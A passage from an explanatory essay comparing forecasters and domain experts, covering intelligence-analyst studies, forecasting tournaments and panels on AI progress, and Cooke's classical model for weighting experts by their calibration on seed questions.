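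The analysts in the comparison made their forecasts on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that this market used points instead of money and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime.

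The study compared the analysts with a statistical method applied to the forecasts of a pool of volunteers, most of them ordinary forecasters rather than superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they have no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst in that study.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of all the studies they could find, Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue that much of the gap came from how the organisers combined the forecasts. The project weighted each selected volunteer's latest forecast by the person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts' market had few trades and no such processing.

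The volunteers' advantage nearly disappeared when Goldstein's team compared the two groups' prediction markets, which did about equally well. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The volunteers' performance relative to the analysts therefore depended on how their forecasts were combined, and nobody applied the volunteers' most successful method to the analysts' judgments.

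Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results. That may have slightly exaggerated its advantage, but several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice can't explain a gap of more than 30%.

Good Judgment has a partial answer. In the following year, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the winning method, so it might have beaten the analysts' market by a similar margin. This inference is plausible, but it combines two comparisons from different years and different sets of questions.

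The analysts may not have been forecasting in their own specialties. They chose which questions to answer, and a commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their real work.

Comparing either group with ordinary intelligence reports is harder still, because the reports often give no numbers. In one study, five analysts read the reports and wrote down the probabilities they thought the writers had meant. The study concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. The commentary *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) disputes this. The analysts' average Brier scores for the same reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who forecast well themselves also inferred accurate probabilities from the reports, so the scores may reflect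 the analysts' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

After setting all this aside, Leech and Yagudin had surprisingly little evidence left. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts was an unpublished extension of that one, in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

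### Specialists who forecast well

Forecasts from Canada's intelligence service give a better picture of specialists doing their normal work. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Middle East and Africa analysts had written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability for internal use. Outside experts then judged whether the events had happened.

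In 94% of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts had better discrimination than junior ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes on 3,622 forecasts, again found very good calibration and discrimination in those they could score.

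This doesn't show that the analysts would beat superforecasters. The analysts chose what to forecast, and a report on a region contains many statements that any informed reader would call nearly certain. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to score, though counting those as half right or half wrong raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Finding out would require asking generalists the same 1,514 questions.

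The Canadian analysts were underconfident, especially on hard or important questions, which shows that specialists are not always overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability made the analysts cautious. The analysts had to defend each judgment to a manager, while the experts in Tetlock's study answered anonymously.

Mandel and Barnes also corrected the analysts' numbers without replacing the analysts. They turned each probability *f* into a more extreme one, *t*:

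*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

With the best-fitting value, *a* = 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. This adjustment reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. An organiser with a long enough record of an expert's forecasts can therefore keep the expert and adjust their forecasts, which removes one reason for bringing in a separate assessor.

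There is no record from which to choose *a* for AI catastrophe, and borrowing a value from elsewhere would be reckless. The Canadian formula would turn a 10% chance of extinction into 0.8%, and the simplified version that Mandel and Barnes proposed for everyday use would turn it into zero. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

Specialists also did better than the public in the first months of COVID-19. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to make four predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) found that the experts were more accurate and better calibrated, even when compared only with the most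 numerate quarter of the laypeople. But the experts badly underestimated the pandemic. Each person gave ranges that should have had a 75% chance of containing the truth, so about three of the four should have contained it, but the experts averaged only 1.8.

These experts beat laypeople but were still poorly calibrated. Numeracy alone did not make up for the laypeople's lack of special knowledge. Tested generalists might have given more sensible ranges, but the study did not include any.

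For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts, along with students and online workers, to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The experts' predictions were closer to the results than the non-experts' were, but the experts were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. That reverses the pattern in Tetlock's nuclear forecasts, where specialists excelled at sorting but had no real lead in calibration. DellaVigna and Pope asked for quantities instead of probabilities, but their result is still a reason to doubt any general rule that experts are good at sorting and bad at numbers.

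Among the experts, citations, academic rank and field did not predict accuracy. The average of their forecasts beat 96% of the individuals. DellaVigna and Pope could identify "superforecasters" among the non-experts partly by their accuracy on other predictions.

### A million questions on four platforms

The largest study of collective forecasting appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. Its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, covers about a million resolved prediction-market contracts from four platforms and twelve domains, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the market probabilities implied, even early on, when traders had little information.

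The study shows that a large group can be well calibrated without an organiser checking anyone's credentials. We can't conclude from it whether generalists are better than experts, because the participants were self-selected and many may be specialists in what they bet on.

But good calibration across all the questions can hide poor calibration in some of them. Suppose a platform gives 5% to a thousand events in each of two domains. If 8% happen in one domain and 2% in the other, 5% happen overall and the platform looks perfectly calibrated. Something like this seems to occur in practice. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasters systematically overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some highly consequential areas, which it doesn't name. An organiser therefore can't assume that a crowd's good overall record applies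 to AI risk, which is also highly consequential.

### Choosing by record instead of job title

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list four ways to improve forecasts of unique political events: find better forecasters, train and organise them well, combine their answers with better algorithms, and let them answer on a finer scale. All four can be used with specialists. An AI researcher can take a 45-minute course, join a team and answer in tenths of a percent, and an organiser can combine the researchers' estimates with any algorithm that works for generalists.

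Atanasov (2023) summarises research suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd can affect its accuracy more than how an organiser questions them or combines their answers. The winner in Goldstein's study depended on how answers were combined, which seems to point the other way, but the winning method gave extra weight to people with good records, so it was partly a form of selection.

Feedback on past forecasts probably also helps. Weather forecasters and bridge players learn quickly whether they were right, and both groups are well calibrated. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers could see their scores. Yet the Canadian analysts forecast well without systematic feedback, so demanding managers may partly substitute for it.

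Generalists have a practical advantage in that thousands of them already have a public forecasting record. Few specialists do, because their jobs rarely require forecasts that anyone can score. That is a reason to test more specialists. The commenter who raised the problem of the rouble saw forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify which experts to trust, more reliably than by looking for a PhD. Leech and Yagudin also suspect that, in a technical field such as machine learning, recruiting competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting might work better than relying on generalists, although they give this only a 40% probability.

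The contests outside AI therefore support choosing assessors by their scores and give little support to excluding people for being experts. An organiser could ask AI researchers and generalists the same questions and appoint the most accurate people from either group. If most of them were AI researchers, the best people to write the dossier would often also be the best people to judge it. The organiser would then need another reason to keep the two jobs separate, such as protecting the estimate from the writers' attachment to their own arguments.

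## Experts and generalists on questions about AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, wars and treaties, which is weak evidence of how well they judge the speed of AI progress. We can check their AI forecasts directly within a few years, using the test scores, revenues and new results that companies and researchers keep publishing.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

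In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, participants made forecasts about the near future as well as about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Choosing people for either their knowledge or their forecasting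 record seems to have improved accuracy a great deal, with little difference between the two.

The experts did better than the generalists on questions about AI. The institute looked at three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

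| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so forecasters would have done well or badly on every row depending on whether they foresaw it. The table is therefore closer to one test than to four, and it favours the experts' forecasts by less than the 65 to 1 or so that we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were unrelated.

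The experts may also have done better because they expected fast progress in general, rather than because they understood AI better. On climate technology, the same optimism made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

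The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so an organiser would have gained much more accuracy by taking the median of several people's forecasts than by choosing a forecaster from the best group.

Individual forecasters were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Their success doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI results.

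### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Four benchmarks are too few to judge any forecaster by. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts about AI every month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

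Each survey has five or six questions. The organisers take topics from research papers, forecasting platforms, statements by AI leaders and panellists' suggestions, then write exact rules for deciding each answer. Panellists see these rules with some background and, where possible, past figures. They give a probability for an event, or usually a low, middle and high estimate for a quantity, and explain their reasons. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

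The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44, so any comparison between the groups partly reflects effort. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences in response rates, and the main results barely changed.

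Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. On forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster or slower progress, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. The exception was drugs, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales revenue from recently approved American drugs by 2040, and experts expected 25%.

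An expert's field made hardly any difference to their forecasts either, but individual experts disagreed widely. One question asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. An organiser who recruits only a handful of experts could therefore get very different estimates depending on who is chosen, whatever their job titles.

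### The panel's forecasts against events

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared many of its forecasts with events in October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that some forecasts in its surveys were wrong. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, an AI model reached the score that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar result from spring 2026. That survey asked about the length of software task,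 in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
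| METR's task length at the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours; median superforecaster: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 20% by 2030 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

Todd puts the programming score even higher, at 53% by the end of 2025. But a commenter on the institute's post noted that the test set had only 15 problems at the time, so the forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems and 33% meant five.

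The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had expected such a result around 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters a similar question in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that even in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

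Each of these probabilities could be reasonable on its own, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The problem is that so many of the misses were in the same direction. Todd found the same pattern in revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

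However, scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast of 75% by 2030 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 94%, but nobody can be sure before 2030 that a forecast of driverless cars providing 20% of trips by then is too high. Some of the panel's other forecasts may therefore turn out to be overestimates, though the ones already proved too low would still be wrong.

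At least one mistake may have come from the background material. The organisers told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of their source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to Todd, most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. For someone who believed the starting point was 2%, a forecast of 4% meant that use would double, so the panellists may have judged the growth fairly well and still forecast too low a figure. A wrong number in an evidence dossier could mislead a whole panel of assessors in the same way, and taking the median of their estimates would not correct the error.

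### People who follow AI closely

Some forecasters did much better at predicting AI benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Almost three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

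Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd later expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most. On RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research, the group's median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too low on a cybersecurity test (they predicted 62% and the result was 82%) and too high on a test of fixing real software faults (they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%). So progress on benchmarks in 2025 was fairly predictable for people who paid close attention, even if few of them were senior researchers.

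Although the experts knew AI well, they predicted its effects on the world less accurately than its benchmark results. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Why generalists expected slower progress

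Geopolitical forecasters learn to start from how often something has happened before and to expect most things to stay as they are. This usually works for coups and treaties. But the history of a fast-moving technology includes several rates of change, and a forecaster has to know the field to choose among them.

The tournament's forecasts of what drives AI progress suggest that many participants chose too low a rate of growth. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with estimates from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Superforecasters expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6.4 to 11% a year and experts by 5.7 to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91%. Over three years, spending would rise by about a third at 11% a year and sevenfold at 91%. Forecasters who expected such slow growth in spending, including most of the tournament's experts, had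 little reason to expect big jumps in test scores.

Test scores are also easy to extrapolate wrongly. Some panellists with low forecasts for FrontierMath thought the fastest progress was over and scores were nearing the flat top of an S-shaped curve. But the best score at the time was about 19%, and an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% is steepest at 50%. Todd admits to a related mistake, overlooking that when scores grow by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

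It helps to convert scores to odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Between June 2024 and August 2025, the top FrontierMath score rose from about 1% to 29%, which multiplied the odds by 39. Over the next 13 months it rose to 94%, which multiplied them by 38. Extending the first rise in percentage points would have given a forecast of about 55% for September 2026, whereas extending the rise in odds would have given more than 90%. The close match is partly luck, and nobody could have been sure the trend would hold, but a forecaster could have seen the trend without inside information from an AI lab.

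Slow updating is another likely cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, a sensible compromise that was bound to be too low if the faster trend continued. The Good Judgment Project's advice to average several estimates would have led to a similar forecast.

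Superforecasters have since changed their minds faster than experts. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. This is encouraging for the separated design because it suggests that generalists can catch up on a technical subject. But they did so after months of news and several surveys, which is more than an assessor would get from reading a dossier once.

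Even after this change, both groups' forecasts for METR's task length were too cautious. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, but some experts Alexander consulted deny there is anything to explain.

### Whether slow forecasts mean underestimated danger

Forecasters who underestimate AI test scores don't necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because that risk also depends on whether people would misuse powerful AI or lose control of it, and whether anyone would intervene in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. Even if it arrived decades earlier than they expected, that probability would only rise from 80% to 100%.

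Expecting little change may also work better for forecasting disasters than for forecasting benchmarks. On the tournament's resolved questions, it improved accuracy partly because the rare events did not happen. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, even though AI was improving faster than they thought. Neither observation is strong evidence about extinction, since a few years without a disaster are almost as likely under a high estimate of the risk as under a low one.

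Forecasters have also misjudged a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many of them had doubted that AI models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Someone estimating the risk of an AI-aided attack would need to judge that capability correctly.

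Faster progress also raises risk directly, because it leaves less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. On those figures, an assessor who wrongly assumed slow progress would understate the risk by a factor of five at most. In 2022, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the risk of extinction, so a difference over speed probably can't account for the whole disagreement.

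### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

An organiser would have a reason to trust a view of long-run risk if accurate forecasters tended to share it. The institute looked for such a pattern in the tournament by dividing participants into four groups according to their accuracy on the resolved questions and comparing their estimates of the risks by 2100, but found none. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

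Two other results fit with this. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it to take longer. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected faster AI progress than the other.

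A weak link between skill and risk estimates could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, and only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill. We would then expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 169 participants. The questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the scores are a poor measure of skill on AI in particular.

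Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk would not show which estimates are correct. If the best short-run forecasters all put the risk at 0.1%, they might share sound judgment or just a habit of expecting little change, which is usually right on short-run questions.

Organisers can still use track records to screen out weak forecasters, and the large gap between the tournament's participants and the public suggests that this is worth doing. But they can't use track records to settle the disagreement among those who pass. An organiser who had kept only the most accurate quarter of the tournament's participants would have had no reason to expect a different estimate of long-run risk than the least accurate quarter would have given. An organiser also can't defend a low estimate by citing superforecasters' success in geopolitics, or a high one by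 citing the experts' better results on four AI questions.

The tournament's designers had foreseen some of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Sempere (2023) also considered superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*.

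The next batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views on existential risk, though the tournament's extinction forecasts run for 78 years.

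## Testing forecasters and weighting them by performance

Most specialists have no track record that an organiser could use to choose assessors. The classical model, which the Delft mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, creates one during the elicitation. Participants answer test questions along with the real ones, and the organiser uses the test results to decide how much each person's answers count, which is called performance weighting. Researchers have used the classical model in more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning.

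### How the classical model turns answers into weights

The test questions, called seed questions, are ones whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, but the participants don't know. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, recommend questions from the participants' field, for example about figures in a report about to come out. They warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer those no better than other people, and an expert's results on them don't predict how well they will do on questions in their field.

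For every question, participants give three numbers. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance that it is below the second (the median) and a 95% chance that it is below the third (the 95th percentile). The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

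After *N* seed questions, the organiser counts how many true values fell into each interval and calculates:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

Here *s*ₖ is the share of true values that fell into interval *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have. The sum Σ is over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as the differences between them increase.

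Even perfectly calibrated people rarely match exactly, so the organiser compares *T* with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large *T* gets by chance. The calibration score is the p-value from this comparison. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a *T* at least this large through bad luck, so a high score is good. Here are four assessors who each answered ten seed questions:

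| Assessor | True values in the four intervals | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| D | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For A, the calculation is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), which is 0.89. A's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer interval. D expected one true value in ten to fall outside the range between the first and third numbers, but eight did. B had no misses, which may mean that B's ranges are too wide. But a calibrated person would also have no misses on ten questions about 35% of the time, so B still scores fairly well.

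People could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organiser constructs a background interval by taking the smallest interval that contains everyone's answers and the true value, then extending it by 10% at each end. The information score is the average of Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ) over the seed questions, where *r*ₖ is the share of the background interval that the participant's interval *k* takes up.

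Suppose the background interval always runs from 0 to 100. If A answers 20, 50 and 80 every time, A's information score is 0.23. If D answers 40, 50 and 60, D's score is 1.15, five times higher. (The same ten true values could produce both sets of results, if one was below 20, three were between 20 and 40, one was just below 50, and the other five mirrored these.)

Each person's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. That gives about 0.19 for A and 0.000006 for D, so A's answers count about 31,000 times as much as D's, even though D was more precise. Calibration usually affects the weights far more than information does, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

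Finally, the organiser gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and takes the weighted average of the participants' probability distributions as the combined estimate. The usual way to choose the cut-off is to try different values, score each resulting combined estimate on the seed questions as if it were another participant, and keep the value that gives the best score. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, explains that the theory required a cut-off but didn't determine its value, and that Simon French suggested this solution. Some practitioners prefer a cut-off so low that everybody keeps some weight.

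Colson and Cooke describe how this worked in a panel on the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species from ships had done to fishing and other uses of the lakes. The 13 seed questions covered quantities such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, which the government had not yet published. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to a few billionths. Two experts got all the weight, split 65% to 35%. Their combined estimate had a calibration score of 0.93, while an equal-weight average of all nine scored 0.04. The median damage estimates were similar either way, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

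### Most experts fail the test

Delft University of Technology's database of expert panels contains the results of dozens of such studies. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 of these studies and found that 75% had calibration scores below 0.05. About 5% of perfectly calibrated people would score that low. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report a similar share among 530 experts in 49 panels since 2006. In 33 of these panels, about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001.

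These people answered questions from their own fields, so the results strongly support the first premise of the separated design, that knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at assigning probabilities. The results don't show that generalists are better, because no generalists took the same tests.

Experts' reputations don't help much in predicting who will pass the test. In six panels that Burgman and colleagues reviewed, experts gave higher ratings to peers with more experience and publications, but those ratings didn't match performance on the test.

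Averaging experts' distributions makes up for much of their poor calibration. In the 33 newer panels, the equal-weight average of all the experts never had a calibration score below 0.04, although most of the individual experts had failed. Overconfident experts give narrow ranges, but when two of them disagree, the average of their distributions covers both ranges.

A low calibration score also doesn't necessarily make someone a bad forecaster. Cooke gives the example of two people who state the probability of rain on 1,000 days. Both use ten values, from 5% to 95%, a hundred times each. For the first person, it rains on exactly 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, 15% of those with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly underconfident, but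 the second has the better Brier score, 0.08 compared with 0.17, and would be far more useful to anyone making plans that depend on the weather.

The example shows that selecting people with the classical model is different from selecting them by Brier score, as superforecasters were. The classical model's emphasis on calibration makes some sense for a separated design, where the dossier is supposed to supply the discrimination and the assessor the calibration. But an organiser who used the model to choose dossier authors might turn away someone like the second forecaster, who knows a lot about rain.

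### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

The Great Lakes comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method does on questions not used to set the weights. The real questions rarely help to answer this, because people turn to expert judgment when there are no data. Researchers later obtained true values for the real questions in only two of the 45 panels conducted up to 2006. The alternative is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and compare the two kinds of weighting on the rest.

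Clemen removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in nine of them, which could easily happen by chance. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the bias with a coin example. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts get equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses include an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way. In both cases, the combined forecast gets worse at predicting the removed toss.

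The coin example uses simpler weights than the classical model does, but the bias should work in the same direction, so the criticism of Clemen's test is fair. The example also shows how much a single question can change the weights, which is a weakness of the method when there are only ten or so seed questions.

Later tests set aside more questions at once. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions, split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights in 33 newer studies, and Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies.

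| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke, half predicting the other half | 26 | 20 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions used for weights | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% of questions used for weights | 49 | 42 |

The tests share many of the same panels, so we can't add up the rows. The method's inventor took part in three of the five comparisons. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Even so, 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good by this measure.

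The advantage of performance weights depends heavily on the measure, though. These later tests compared the product of the calibration and information scores, and performance weights scored higher because they gave narrower ranges. On the questions set aside in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5, so both results are good, and equal weights were no worse on calibration alone. A range half as wide may be very useful to an engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall, but the case for performance weights is much weaker for someone who mainly wants a trustworthy probability.

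Cooke and colleagues also compared how close the medians came to the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of averaging whole distributions with equal weights. Equal weighting of whole distributions therefore gave an error only about 13% larger than performance weighting did. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no seed questions.

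Performance weights are useful only if the differences between experts are more than luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were just luck, the real experts' average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 panels, but it was in 20. So some experts do seem to be better than their colleagues, at least on similar questions in the same session.

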